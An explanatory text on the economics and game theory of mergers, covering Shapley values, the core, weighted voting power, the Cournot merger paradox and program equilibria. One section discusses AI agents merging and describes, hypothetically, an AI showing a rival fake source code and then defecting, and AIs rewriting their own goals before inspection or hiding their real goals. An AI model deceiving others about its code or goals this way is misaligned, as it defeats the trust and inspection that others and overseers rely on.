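With three players, a pair's gain from merging is one sixth of the amount by which their complementarity when the third player is absent exceeds their complementarity when that player is present. The table applies this formula to four games. In the glove game, Priya owns a left glove, Quinn and Rosa each own a right glove, and a matching pair sells for 1.

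| Game | Complementarity without Priya | Complementarity with Priya | Joint share apart | Joint share merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | −1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Gloves | 0 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Quinn and Rosa can earn 0.8 without Priya | 0.8 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.9 |

Under the Shapley value, merging leaves Quinn and Rosa slightly worse off in the last game, although it helped them under Vohra and Ray's solution. Their Shapley values already reflect what they could earn without Priya, because they add 0.8 in every order where both arrive before her. Vohra and Ray's solution uses that sum only as a minimum until the pair merge. So the same merger can help or hurt the pair, depending on how the prize would be divided without it.

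*Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* also separates a merger into two simpler contracts. Under an exclusive contract, Rosa can't work with Priya unless Quinn is there. Under an inclusive contract, Quinn can use Rosa's resources even when Rosa is absent, but can't stop her from using them with Priya. The profit from a merger is the sum of the profits from these contracts. In the majority game, each contract raises Quinn and Rosa's joint share by one sixth. In the unanimity game, the exclusive contract changes nothing, because Rosa and Priya can't win without Quinn anyway, and the inclusive contract lowers Quinn and Rosa's joint share by one sixth, because Rosa loses her veto.

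This suggests that players can sometimes gain more by forming a partnership than by merging. Platz and Østerdal (2010), in *Forming and Dissolving Partnerships in Cooperative Game Situations*, study partnerships in which every member can veto any member's cooperation with outsiders. If Quinn and Rosa form one in the glove game, no sale can happen without all three people, so each gets a third. Together the pair gets two thirds, which is twice what they had before and more than the half they would get by merging. Platz and Østerdal prove that under the Shapley value, players in a convex game never have a reason to dissolve a partnership. Merging can leave players worse off even in a convex game, as it does in the unanimity game, where it lowers the pair's share.

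### Can a division rule be neutral about mergers?

A designer might want a rule under which merging and splitting never change the total that the people involved receive. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, prove that no such rule exists, even for convex games, if payoffs also cannot depend on players' names. This condition means that players in identical positions receive the same amount.

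The proof relies on different groups merging into the same two-player game. Suppose four people earn 1 each alone, 2 in pairs, 3 in threes and 6 all together. Their positions are identical, so each gets 1.5, and if three of them merge, a neutral rule has to give the merged player 4.5. In the resulting game, the merged player could earn 3 alone, the remaining person could earn 1 alone, and together they earn 6. Knudsen and Østerdal then describe three other people to whom a neutral rule has to give 2 each. When two of these merge, the result is the same two-player game, so the rule has to give the merged player 4.5 again, but neutrality requires 4, the total the two received before merging.

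Some rules remove either the temptation to merge or the temptation to split. Dividing everything equally among the players never rewards a merger, but it gives everyone a reason to split. The Shapley value can reward either. In one of Knudsen and Østerdal's convex games, one person alone earns 1, a pair earns 3, a group of three earns 6 and all four together earn 9. The Shapley value gives each person 2.25, but if two merge, their joint share rises from 4.5 to about 4.67. Knudsen and Østerdal also report that Derks and Tijs found conditions in 2000 that make a merger profitable under the Shapley value when the population divides into several merging groups.

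In voting games, whether merging helps two players depends on the voting rule. *Collusion Properties of Values* (Haller, 1994) studies proxy agreements, in which one player acts for two. It shows that such an agreement can lower the two players' joint Shapley value when votes have unequal weights, but never does so under one person, one vote, apart from trivial cases. Suppose ten people have one vote each and two of them merge. Their joint Shapley value rises from 20% to 22.2% of the total for any quota from two votes to nine, but falls to 11.1% if the quota is ten.

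Another measure of power, the Banzhaf value, treats every coalition of the other players as equally likely, instead of every order of arrival. In voting, it is the chance that a player's vote decides the result if everyone else votes by tossing a coin. According to Knudsen and Østerdal, Ehud Lehrer proved in 1988 that two players never lose by merging under this value. In fact, the merged player's value equals the sum of the original two. Casajus shows that, with more than two players, the Banzhaf value is the only one that combines this kind of neutrality with a basic condition on players who add only what they could earn alone. However, Banzhaf values don't usually add up to the total available. In the three-person majority game, each player has a value of a half, so paying them all would take 1.5, but the prize is only 1.

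### Merging and annexing votes

Shareholders, parties in a parliament and member states of the International Monetary Fund can have unequal voting weights. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, study what such voters gain by merging, annexing one another or splitting. They measure power with the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value of a game in which a winning coalition earns 1, and the Banzhaf index, which rescales the Banzhaf values so that they add up to 1.

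The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices can disagree about whether a merger increases voters' power. Suppose six people have one vote each and a proposal needs five votes. Any two of them together have a third of the power on both indices. If they merge, their Shapley–Shubik index rises to 40%, but their Banzhaf index falls to 29%. Their individual chances of casting the deciding vote added up to 5 in 16 before the merger, and the merged voter's chance is the same. But each of the other four now has a 6 in 32 chance instead of 5 in 32, so the merged voter has a smaller share of the total. The merger doesn't hurt the pair if they care only about influencing decisions, but they lose money if they are paid according to the Banzhaf index.

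When every vote is necessary, Aziz and colleagues show that merging always reduces the group's power on either index. If *s* voters out of *n* merge, their share falls from *s*/*n* to 1/(*n* − *s* + 1). For example, if five members of a ten-member council with a unanimity rule merged, their share would fall from half of the power to a sixth. In other voting games, working out whether a merger increases the group's power is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every large case.

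Annexation is easier to make profitable than merging, because a voter that takes over another's weight counts only its own gain and ignores the other's loss. Felsenthal and Machover proved in 1998 that annexing never lowers a voter's Shapley–Shubik index. It can lower the Banzhaf index. Aziz and colleagues give an example with a quota of 11 and weights of 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. If the largest voter annexes one of the smallest, its Banzhaf index falls from 47.8% to 47.2%. Annexing a larger voter can also raise the Banzhaf index less than annexing a smaller one. With a quota of 9 and weights of 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, a voter of weight 3 reaches 40% by annexing the other voter of weight 3, but 41.2% by annexing the voter of weight 2.

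Splitting reverses a merger, so it can also help or hurt. Suppose three voters have two votes each and one of them splits into two voters with one vote each. The effect on that voter's Shapley–Shubik index depends on the quota:

| Quota | Before splitting | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting in two can never double a voter's power on the Shapley–Shubik index, but can divide it by as much as (*n* + 1)/2. Finding a profitable split is also NP-hard, but this gives real elections less protection than it might seem to. In simulations with 5 to 24 voters and random quotas, trying every split into two whole-number weights found a profitable one in more than 95% of games under the Shapley–Shubik index and more than 92% under the Banzhaf index. Most splits were harmful, so a voter who split at random would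 usually lose power.

### Merging and the core

The core, an alternative to the Shapley value, contains every division of the total that no coalition can improve on by leaving. In the glove game (Knudsen and Østerdal's paper has the same game without the gloves), the only division in the core gives everything to Priya. If Quinn received even 0.1, Priya and Rosa could leave and share that 0.1 between them. Competition between the owners of right gloves drives their share to zero.

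After Quinn and Rosa merge, Priya can no longer make a deal with one of them against the other. Each side can now only threaten to walk away, and neither can earn anything alone. Every division of the gains between them is therefore in the core, from everything for Priya to nothing for her. The merger has turned a competitive market into a negotiation between two monopolists, and the core doesn't determine how they will split the gains.

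A merger can also create a core where there was none. In the three-person majority game, any two people can improve on a division that gives them less than the whole prize. Every division gives at least one pair less than the whole prize, so the core is empty and no agreement is stable. If Quinn and Rosa merge, the core contains only one division, in which they take the whole prize and Priya gets nothing.

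Merging never removes a division from the core, provided that the merged player receives the sum of what its founders had, because merging only removes possible objections. Ten players have 1,022 coalitions that could threaten to leave, not counting the whole group. If two players merge, 510 remain, because coalitions that contain one of the two without the other are no longer possible.

The glove game also shows why it is hard for a rule that always picks from the core to discourage mergers. Before the merger, such a rule must give Quinn and Rosa nothing. Afterwards, Priya and the merged player are in identical positions, so a rule that ignores names must give each of them half. Knudsen and Østerdal prove that, across all games with a core, such a rule will reward merging in some and splitting in others.

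In convex games, the Dutta–Ray solution, which picks the most equal division in the core, never rewards merging. For example, when all three people must agree, it gives them a third each, so Quinn and Rosa would again reduce their joint share by merging, from two thirds to a half.

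## Can agents trust each other enough to merge?

Two agents that have agreed on weights still have to carry out the merger, and each may doubt that the other will do what it promised. An agent can't settle this just by showing the other its source code, because the code may be fake. In *Proof of Collusion*, a contributor called Nisan imagines an AI writing a program that cooperates with anyone who cooperates in return. The AI presents this program to a rival as its own source code. The rival checks the program and cooperates, but the AI is running different code and defects.

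### Building the new agent together

Tim Freeman proposed a way round this problem, which Dai calls secure joint construction. An AI that wants to prove what code it runs lets the other side help monitor the construction of a replacement. It then gives the replacement all its resources and shuts down. Two AIs could merge in much the same way:

| Step | Problem it addresses | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
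| The AIs agree on a design | They want different things | They can reach a deal, and both understand what the design will do |
| They build the new AI at a site both monitor | The code an AI shows may not be the code it runs | Neither can tamper with the tools, chips or site unnoticed |
| They transfer their resources in stages | Whoever hands over everything first is at the other's mercy | Each can see what the other owns and has transferred |
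| The originals shut down | A surviving original could try to take its resources back | Neither has a hidden copy or reserve |

Suppose each AI starts with 100 units and they take turns transferring 10 to a new AI, so neither is ever more than 10 units ahead. Once each has transferred 60, the new AI has 120 units and each original has 40, so an original that stops then faces a much stronger opponent. One supporter of the idea on LessWrong argued that the AIs could arrange the process so that any deviation helps the other side. For example, they could design the new AI to serve only the party that kept its word.

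A critic with business experience replied that almost every deal involves some cheating, and in a new form each time. The steps in the table protect only against kinds of cheating the parties have thought of. The supporter expected AIs to devise a much more secure process than people could, which may be true, but AIs would also be better at cheating.

When asked for a version simple enough to program, Dai described a trusted construction service. Each player sends it a program, and the service builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. Each player can then let a machine move for them. Suppose two players face a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. Both send the same program, which cooperates if both players let the machine move for them and otherwise defects. If both do, they get 3 each. If only one does, the machine defects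 and the other player gets at most 1. Neither player then has a reason to refuse, but only because the model assumes that both already trust the service.

### Changing goals before the inspection

Ngo objects that joint construction shows what the new agent wants, which may differ from what the old one wanted. An AI might demand extra cake, claiming that it would get very angry without it. Even if this is a lie, the AI can make it true by replacing itself, under the other side's supervision, with an agent that would get angry.

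The division of 100 hectares between Alice and Bob shows how much Bob could gain from this trick. His utility was the square root of his hectares, and these diminishing returns left him with only 33.3 hectares under Nash's rule. If he changes his utility before the talks to his hectares raised to the power 0.9, which is much closer to proportional, he gets 47.4 hectares. By his original standard, his utility rises from 5.8 to 6.9. An inspection would confirm that his new preferences are real.

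A drawback of the change is that the merged agent will serve the altered Bob, and so will take gambles that the original Bob would have refused. The original Bob would have preferred any guaranteed holding above 25 hectares to a coin toss for all 100, but the altered Bob would prefer the coin toss unless he were guaranteed more than 46.

Dai replied that the two sides would have to base the merger on each AI's real goals, perhaps using records of how developers trained it, and that a superintelligent AI could probably guess another's goals quite well. Ngo doubted this, because an equally intelligent AI could put as much effort into deceiving the first as the first puts into detecting deception. How an AI behaved when it was less capable might help, but it is hard to tell whether an AI has sincerely changed its goals or just got better at hiding them.

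Ngo also argued that an AI that could discover a rival's original goals wouldn't need joint construction, while one that couldn't would still be open to the trick. The first claim is too strong, because knowing a rival's goals doesn't guarantee that the merged agent will follow the agreed compromise, and joint construction would still help with that.

A participant in the exchange also suggested that AIs might learn to reveal their inner workings verifiably, but only to others that do the same. In the Cold War, according to this account, the United States and the Soviet Union deliberately left some of each other's spies in place. If a flock of geese set off the warning radars, the spies could tell their own side that no attack was under way. Mutual disclosure would make it harder for AIs to lie about their current goals. To stop an AI from changing its goals before disclosing them, the disclosure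 would have to cover its past as well, or begin before it had any reason to change them.

### When secrets block a good deal

Secrets can prevent a good deal even when nobody can break a contract. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) gives the classic result. Suppose Alice owns a painting that is equally likely to be worth $80 or $300 to her, and equally likely to be worth $100 or $400 to Bob. Each knows only their own value. A sale could benefit both of them unless Alice's value is $300 and Bob's is $100. Can any set of perfectly enforced rules ensure that every worthwhile sale takes place?

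If Bob's value is $100, he gets the painting half the time, so he will pay at most $50 on average. If his value is $400, he should always get it. But he could pretend that his value is $100, pay $50 on average and get the painting half the time, for an average gain of $150. He will be honest only if that gains him at least as much, so he can be charged at most $250. Averaged over his two possible values, Bob pays at most $150.

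If Alice's value is $300, she sells half the time and needs at least $150 on average. If her value is $80, she should always sell, but she could pretend that it is $300, collect the same $150 on average and keep the painting half the time. Pretending is worth $190 to her, so she needs at least that much to be honest. Averaged over the two values, Alice needs $170, which is $20 more than Bob will pay.

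Some worthwhile sales have to fail unless an outsider covers the difference. *Can Withholding or Damage Improve Welfare in Bilateral Trade Mechanisms?* (Manea and Maskin, 2020) gives a formula for cases like this one. When the painting is worth $80 to Alice and $100 to Bob, they complete the sale only about 71% of the time, even under the best possible rules.

Myerson and Satterthwaite prove the general result for two independent values, each of which can fall anywhere in a continuous range. If the ranges overlap, no rules can meet all three of these conditions without a subsidy: both sides do best by being honest, both are willing to take part, and the object always goes to whoever values it more. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, the best rules produce a sale only when Bob's value is at least $25 higher than Alice's. A sale would be worthwhile for half of all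 pairs of values, but only 28% of pairs lead to one. The missed sales are those with the smallest gains, so Alice and Bob still get 84% of the possible gains on average.

A simple game achieves this best result. Alice and Bob each name a price, and if Bob's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, Alice asks for $51.67 if she values the painting at $40, and Bob offers $48.33 if he values it at $60. So they don't trade, although both would have gained from a sale at $50.

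Merging agents have a similar problem when they set the weights. A fair weight depends on how much each agent would get without the merger, and each has a reason to exaggerate that amount. Joint construction enforces whatever they agree to, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem already assumes perfect enforcement.

The theorem has exceptions. A price of $2 produces every worthwhile sale if the object is worth either $1 or $4 to the seller and either $0 or $3 to the buyer. Manea and Maskin cite a 1987 result that the conflict can disappear if each party owns part of the object at the start. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that each person's utility is money plus the value of the object. They find that efficient trade is then usually possible if utilities don't depend too strongly on private information.

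Timing also matters. If Bob doesn't yet know what the painting is worth to him, he could agree to pay an extra $20 whatever happens. This covers the shortfall, and he and Alice can each expect to gain $55. But if he already knows that his value is $100, he will refuse, because he would lose $20 on average. Merging may therefore be easier for agents that don't yet have many secrets from each other than for established rivals.

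### Keeping some power

Ngo proposes coalitional agency as an alternative to a full merger. The members keep some power and agree on a procedure for making decisions. Ngo wants the procedure to be incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by reporting honestly and following the rules. Maximizing a weighted sum of the members' utilities is not incentive-compatible, because members can gain by misreporting their utilities.

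In Ngo's best-known example, cut-and-choose, Alice cuts a cake and Bob picks a piece, so Alice can guarantee herself half by her own standard without trusting him. But this protection can be wasteful. If the cake is half vanilla and half chocolate, and Alice likes only vanilla while Bob likes only chocolate, a merged agent could give each of them everything they want. If Alice instead has to cut without knowing Bob's taste, she will put half the vanilla in each piece and lose half of what she wanted.

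Cut-and-choose isn't fully incentive-compatible either. Suppose Alice likes both flavours equally and knows that Bob likes only chocolate. She can cut one piece that contains just over half the chocolate and nothing else. Bob takes it, and Alice gets nearly three quarters of the cake.

Members can also divide responsibilities. Ngo gives the example of a married couple in which each partner makes some of the decisions. Their choices may clash if they haven't had a chance to talk. In principle, they could do better if one partner decided everything and took full account of the other's wishes. But the partner in charge would then have little reason to keep taking those wishes into account, and the other would be foolish to rely on it.

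Dividing responsibilities can leave agents worse off even when their decisions don't conflict. Suppose Alice chooses the couple's home and Bob chooses their holidays. Each can pick an option worth 5 to themselves and 0 to the other, or one worth 4 to both. If each picks their own favourite, they get 5 each. A single agent that made both choices and weighted Alice and Bob equally would pick the options worth 4 to both, giving them 8 each.

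| | Efficiency | Honesty | Temptation to renege |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new agent decides everything | 8 each, if it knows their wishes | Each may exaggerate before the merger | High during the transfer, none once the originals are gone |
| Alice decides everything for both | 8 each, if she keeps her promise | Bob may exaggerate his wishes | High for Alice |
| Each decides some matters | 5 each | Neither has to report anything | Low, because neither relies on a promise |

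Members could also use random-ballot voting, in which each names an option and a randomly drawn ballot decides. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the procedure uses chance. Suppose Alice wants a seaside holiday and Bob wants the mountains. Each values their favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a trip to the lakes at 0.7. If they vote for their favourites, each has an expected utility of 0.5. If both vote for the lakes, each gets 0.7. Ngo expects members to bargain their way to compromises like this, though bargaining also gives them a reason to start from extreme positions. But if Alice votes for the lakes, Bob can raise his expected utility to 0.85 by still voting for the mountains.

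A modified ballot removes this temptation. Each voter names a consensus option and a fallback. If everyone names the same consensus option, it wins. Otherwise, a fallback drawn at random wins. Alice and Bob can then both safely name the lakes as their consensus option, because if either refuses, the result returns to 0.5 each.

One critic of Ngo's proposal argued that incentive compatibility rules out very little. By the revelation principle, any equilibrium of any bargaining game has an honest equivalent. A coordinator asks the players for their private information and then makes the moves they would have made, so they gain nothing by lying. The outcome may still be poor. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem limits coalitional agency as much as it limits any other voluntary deal between agents with private information.

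### Cooperating without merging

The modified ballot works because each vote for the lakes takes effect only if the other voter makes the same choice. If separate agents can make conditional commitments like this in general, they may not need to merge.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects, and they then get 3 each. If one player submits a different program instead, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

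This program is fragile, because one extra space in the other program's code makes it defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study programs that look for proofs instead. One of them cooperates if it can find a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each seems to need the other's answer first. If there were a short enough proof that they cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, this is enough for such a proof to exist. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

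Simulation is simpler. A program can cooperate outright 5% of the time, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its choice. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, so both cooperate. A player who always defects against this program gets only 1.2 on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that the method is easy to implement and works with programs that are hard to interpret. But the paper also notes that it can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's approach can, and that with three players the simulations multiply.

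*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a much more general result. Its commitment devices can be programs, contracts or agents acting for someone else. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire either a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Each spouse does at least as well with a flexible lawyer whichever kind the other hires, so both can hire one and avoid a costly fight.

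Conditional commitments need careful wording. If two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each device respond to the other side's device rather than the action that device chooses. The lawyers, for example, respond to the type of lawyer they face.

With a rich enough set of commitment devices, players in any two-person game can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent. Some of these outcomes require a lottery. Suppose two players can fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. The devices can decide who fights by a lottery that neither player can rig, which gives each player an average of 5. The commitments are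 voluntary, since either player can decline to use a device and play the original game.

The theorem doesn't determine which outcome the players will reach, so they still have to bargain. For example, mutual defection remains an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructions that may not be natural in real life. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. But partial knowledge can still help. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs sustained more cooperation as they learned more about each other.

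*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that when players have private information, conditional commitments can reach only outcomes in which nobody gains by misrepresenting what they know. Even with these commitments, Alice and Bob would miss some worthwhile sales of the painting.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) removes this limit by letting players set conditions for proving their private information. In the paper's example, one country offers another a share of a disputed territory. The first country thinks the second is unlikely to have a strong army, so it offers too little, and the second goes to war if it is strong. A strong country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but it keeps them out because they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. Both can avoid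 the war if the strong country can reveal everything only once the first has committed to a fair split and to not attacking.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices, players can reach every efficient outcome that leaves each of them willing to take part. In 2022 they considered such devices beyond the abilities of existing systems. Their proof treats each player's private information as fixed, so it doesn't cover agents that change their goals before revealing them.

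### What a merger still adds

When two agents know all their options and have no secrets, a merger can't achieve anything for them that conditional commitments couldn't. But commitments cover only the situations the agents wrote them for. Suppose Alice promises to choose the home they both like if Bob does the same for holidays, and then one of them gets a job offer abroad. Their agreement doesn't cover jobs, so they have to bargain again.

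A merged agent can score the new option immediately, but this helps only if its weights still make sense in the new situation. Ngo objected to fixed weights because they may not. A procedure such as random-ballot voting also covers new decisions and leaves both partners with some say, but it may be less efficient.

Separate agents keep learning things the other doesn't know, and each new piece of private information can spoil another deal. After a merger, a single agent holds all the new information, so the original agents face the problem of honesty only once, when they negotiate its design. But if private information makes that negotiation fail, they lose all the later benefits too.

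As Dai conceded, separate agents could get much the same benefit by rewriting their own goals to match. But each agent would then need assurance about the other's code, which joint construction is meant to provide.

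## What happens to markets when traders or firms merge?

The first welfare theorem is the main theoretical reason for trusting competitive markets. In a competitive equilibrium, all traders buy the goods they like best among those they can afford, and supply equals demand at the going prices. According to the theorem, every such equilibrium is on the Pareto frontier if everything people care about has a market and everyone would always like a little more of something.

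To prove this, suppose dividing the same goods differently would make Alice better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, Alice's new bundle must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, or they could have bought something better for the same money. So the new bundles cost more in total than the old ones. But the old and new bundles are made up of the same goods at the same prices, so this is impossible.

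The proof works whether a trader is a person, a married couple or a merged AI, but it requires every trader to take prices as given, which makes sense only for traders too small to affect them. Suppose the price buyers will pay, minus the cost of production, is $12 minus the number of units on sale. Many small sellers will keep selling until the price falls to cost, at 12 units, and buyers then gain $72 in total. If the sellers merge, the merged seller earns the most, $36, by selling 6 units. Buyers then gain $18, and the other $18 of possible gains is lost. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which no longer applies because the merged seller can affect the price.

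Traders can also lose their independence without merging. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers AI programs that shop for people and sometimes misjudge what they want. These mistakes don't distort market prices if each shopper has little effect on prices and the mistakes are independent and cancel out on average. If ten thousand legally separate shoppers use the same biased program, their mistakes are not independent and don't cancel out. The paper also describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. If some machines copy themselves too fast and buyers can't reliably tell them apart from the others, the first welfare theorem fails completely, and machines end up producing only more machines while people consume nothing.

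### Why competition needs separate traders

The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by leaving. Economists can use it to study markets without assuming that anyone takes prices as given. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth conjectured that as the number of traders grows, the core shrinks until only competitive outcomes remain. Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved this in 1963 for markets that grow by adding traders identical to the existing ones.

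Suppose a group of *r* landowners and *w* workers can grow 10√(*rw*) tonnes of wheat. One of each can grow 10 tonnes, and in the core they can split it in any way. With two of each, extreme splits are unstable. If each landowner got 4 tonnes and each worker 6, two landowners and one worker would have 14 tonnes between them. They could leave and grow 14.1. The core keeps shrinking as more people join:

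| Landowners and workers | What each landowner can get in the core |
|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0 to 10 tonnes |
| 2 of each | 4.14 to 5.86 |
| 3 of each | 4.49 to 5.51 |
| 10 of each | 4.87 to 5.13 |
| 100 of each | 4.99 to 5.01 |

In a competitive market, each person would get 5 tonnes. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, proved that the core and the competitive outcomes are the same when there is a continuum of traders, each of them negligible.

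If all ten workers in a group of twenty merge into one bloc, a landowner can get anything from 0 to 5.13 tonnes. The upper limit stays the same because the bloc can still threaten to leave with the other nine landowners. The lower limit falls because the ten landowners can no longer threaten to leave with only nine of the workers.

If the workers instead form two blocs of five, the blocs compete with each other. Each landowner must then get at least 4.77 tonnes, since otherwise six landowners could do better by leaving with one of the blocs. Shitovitz (1973), in *Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, proved a general version of this result. When two large traders of the same type face a continuum of small ones, the core contains only competitive outcomes. So merging everyone on one side of a market into a single bloc can do far more damage than merging them into two equal blocs.

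The result depends on an odd feature of the core, which HET Website's *Atoms Revisited* explains with two hotels of equal quality. The large one has a hundred guests paying $100 each, and the small one has three guests paying $50 each. The small hotel could drop its guests and offer their rooms to three of the large hotel's guests for $70. This possible deal rules out the original prices, even though the large hotel could replace the guests it lost with the three the small hotel dropped. A real hotel with nearly all the rooms in town would probably keep some power over prices.

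Economists have also disagreed about what a large trader represents. Jean Gabszewicz and Jacques Drèze suggested that it could be a syndicate whose members let a representative make all their decisions. Werner Hildenbrand objected that every member would need to have the same preferences and possessions and receive the same goods. A merged agent that maximizes Harsanyi's weighted sum of its founders' utilities partly answers this objection, because it can serve founders who want different things. But Shitovitz's result for two large traders requires them to have identical preferences, and two merged agents rarely would.

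### When a bloc loses

A bloc can also end up worse off than its members were when they acted separately. Aumann's "Disadvantageous Monopolies" (1973) gives examples, and Postlewaite and Rosenthal's "Disadvantageous Syndicates" (1974) takes up the same problem.

A small glove market shows how this can happen. Quinn and Rosa each own a right glove, Priya owns one left glove, and Sam owns two. A matching pair sells for $1. Sam has enough left gloves for both Quinn and Rosa, so Priya adds nothing and gets nothing in the core. But Quinn and Rosa can still use her glove to bargain with Sam. If Sam offers either of them less than $1, that person can turn to Priya, who will accept almost nothing. The only division in the core therefore gives Quinn and Rosa $1 each.

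If Quinn and Rosa merge, neither can leave Sam without the other. Priya can match only one of their gloves, so leaving would bring them only $1 in total. The core therefore allows them anything from $1 to $2 together, rather than the $2 they were certain of before. Under the Shapley value, their joint share is about $1.17 with or without the merger.

### The merger paradox

A merger can hurt the firms that merge even when they don't bargain with their customers. In the model that Antoine Cournot published in 1838, each firm chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and total output determines the price. Suppose again that the margin on each unit, price minus cost, is $12 minus $1 for every unit produced in the market. Three firms produce 3 units each, so the margin is $3 and each firm earns $9. If two of them merge, the two remaining firms produce 4 units each, so the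 margin is $4 and each earns $16. The merged firm earns $2 less than the two firms that formed it earned together, while the outsider's profit rises from $9 to $16.

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980), in *Losses from Merger*, divide the change in the merged firm's profit into two parts. If the outsider kept producing 3 units, the merged firm would cut its output from 6 units to 4.5 and earn $20.25, a gain of $2.25. But the outsider responds to the higher price by producing more, which reduces the merged firm's profit by $4.25.

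The merged firm could earn the old $18 if it could commit to producing 6 units, the total its founders produced. But an outsider that expects to face a single profit-maximising firm won't believe such a promise, because a single firm would rather produce 4.5 units when the outsider produces 3.

With identical firms, constant costs and a straight-line demand curve, a merger of *k* firms out of *n* is profitable only if

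(*n* + 1)² > *k*(*n* − *k* + 2)²

If four firms in an industry of five merge, they exactly break even. Salant and colleagues show that in an industry of any size, a merger of less than 80% of the firms lowers their combined profit. In an industry of ten, eight firms would lose by merging, but nine would gain. In an industry of 2,500, even merging 98% of the firms would be unprofitable. A merger of all the firms is always profitable, because no competitors remain.

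Cost savings can make an otherwise unprofitable merger profitable, but only if they are large enough. If each of the three firms also paid $1 to keep its plant open, the merged firm could save $1 by closing one plant, but it would still be $1 worse off than before.

The model fits badly with the fact that pairs of firms merge in nearly every industry. Salant and colleagues, who published a later version in 1983 as *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, offer three explanations. Firms may not behave as Cournot assumed. Some real mergers may lose money, and there is historical evidence that many have. Or executives may foresee the losses and avoid such mergers, in which case economists can't treat the number of firms as given and need a theory of which firms will merge.

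### Splitting a firm in two

With the same numbers, firms also have a reason to split. Suppose two firms each earn $16, and one owner divides its firm into two competing divisions. There are now three sellers earning $9 each, so this owner gets $18 and the rival gets $9. But the rival can do the same. In the table, the first number is owner 1's profit.

| | Owner 2 stays whole | Owner 2 splits |
|---|---|---|
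| Owner 1 stays whole | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| Owner 1 splits | 18, 9 | 11.5, 11.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both owners split and end up poorer.

The splitting can continue past two divisions. Each owner's best response is to have one more division than the rival. With ten divisions each, each owner's profit falls to about $3.30. If new divisions cost nothing, the owners never both want to stop, and output approaches the competitive 12 units. Corchón's *Oligopolistic Competition Among Groups* (1991) uses two examples to show that this freedom to create firms can lead to perfect competition even with only a few owners.

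In *Divisionalization, Franchising, and Divestiture Incentives in Oligopoly*, Baye, Crocker and Ju (1996) assume that each division costs money to set up. Owners still split their firms, which lowers profits but leaves society better off. With linear demand and costs, two owners create the number of divisions that is best for society, and larger groups of owners create too many. In the example, if each division costs $1, two owners create two divisions each, and four is the best total. Three owners would also create two each, for a total of six, which is too many.

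If each owner has to pay to enter the market, some may stay out because they expect competition between divisions to wipe out their profits. Corchón and González-Maestre (2000), in *On the competitive effects of divisionalization*, show that such a market can end up with only a few owners even when the entry cost is tiny. They suggest that their results may explain why fast-food chains have so many competing outlets, or that results this extreme may point to a flaw in Cournot's model.

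In this market, the owner also has to give up control of the divisions to gain from splitting, whereas a merger would centralize control. Once a rival has cut its output to 3 units, the owner would want the two divisions to produce 4.5 units between them instead of 6. If the rival suspects that the owner can make them do this, the split has no effect. Franchising can help because franchisees keep much of their own profit and have their own reasons to compete.

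### When firms compete on price

*Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition* (Deneckere and Davidson, 1985) finds that the merger paradox disappears when firms sell somewhat different products and choose prices instead of quantities. In this model, mergers of any size are profitable, and larger ones are more profitable.

Suppose three ice-cream stands have no costs. Each sells 22 cones, minus 3 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar that each rival charges. In equilibrium, each charges $5.50 and earns $90.75. If two stands merge, they raise their prices to $7, because some customers who leave one stand go to its partner. The third stand also raises its price, to $6.

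| | Each merging stand earns | The third stand earns |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | $90.75 | $90.75 |
| Two merge | $98 | $108 |
| All three merge | $121 | $121 |

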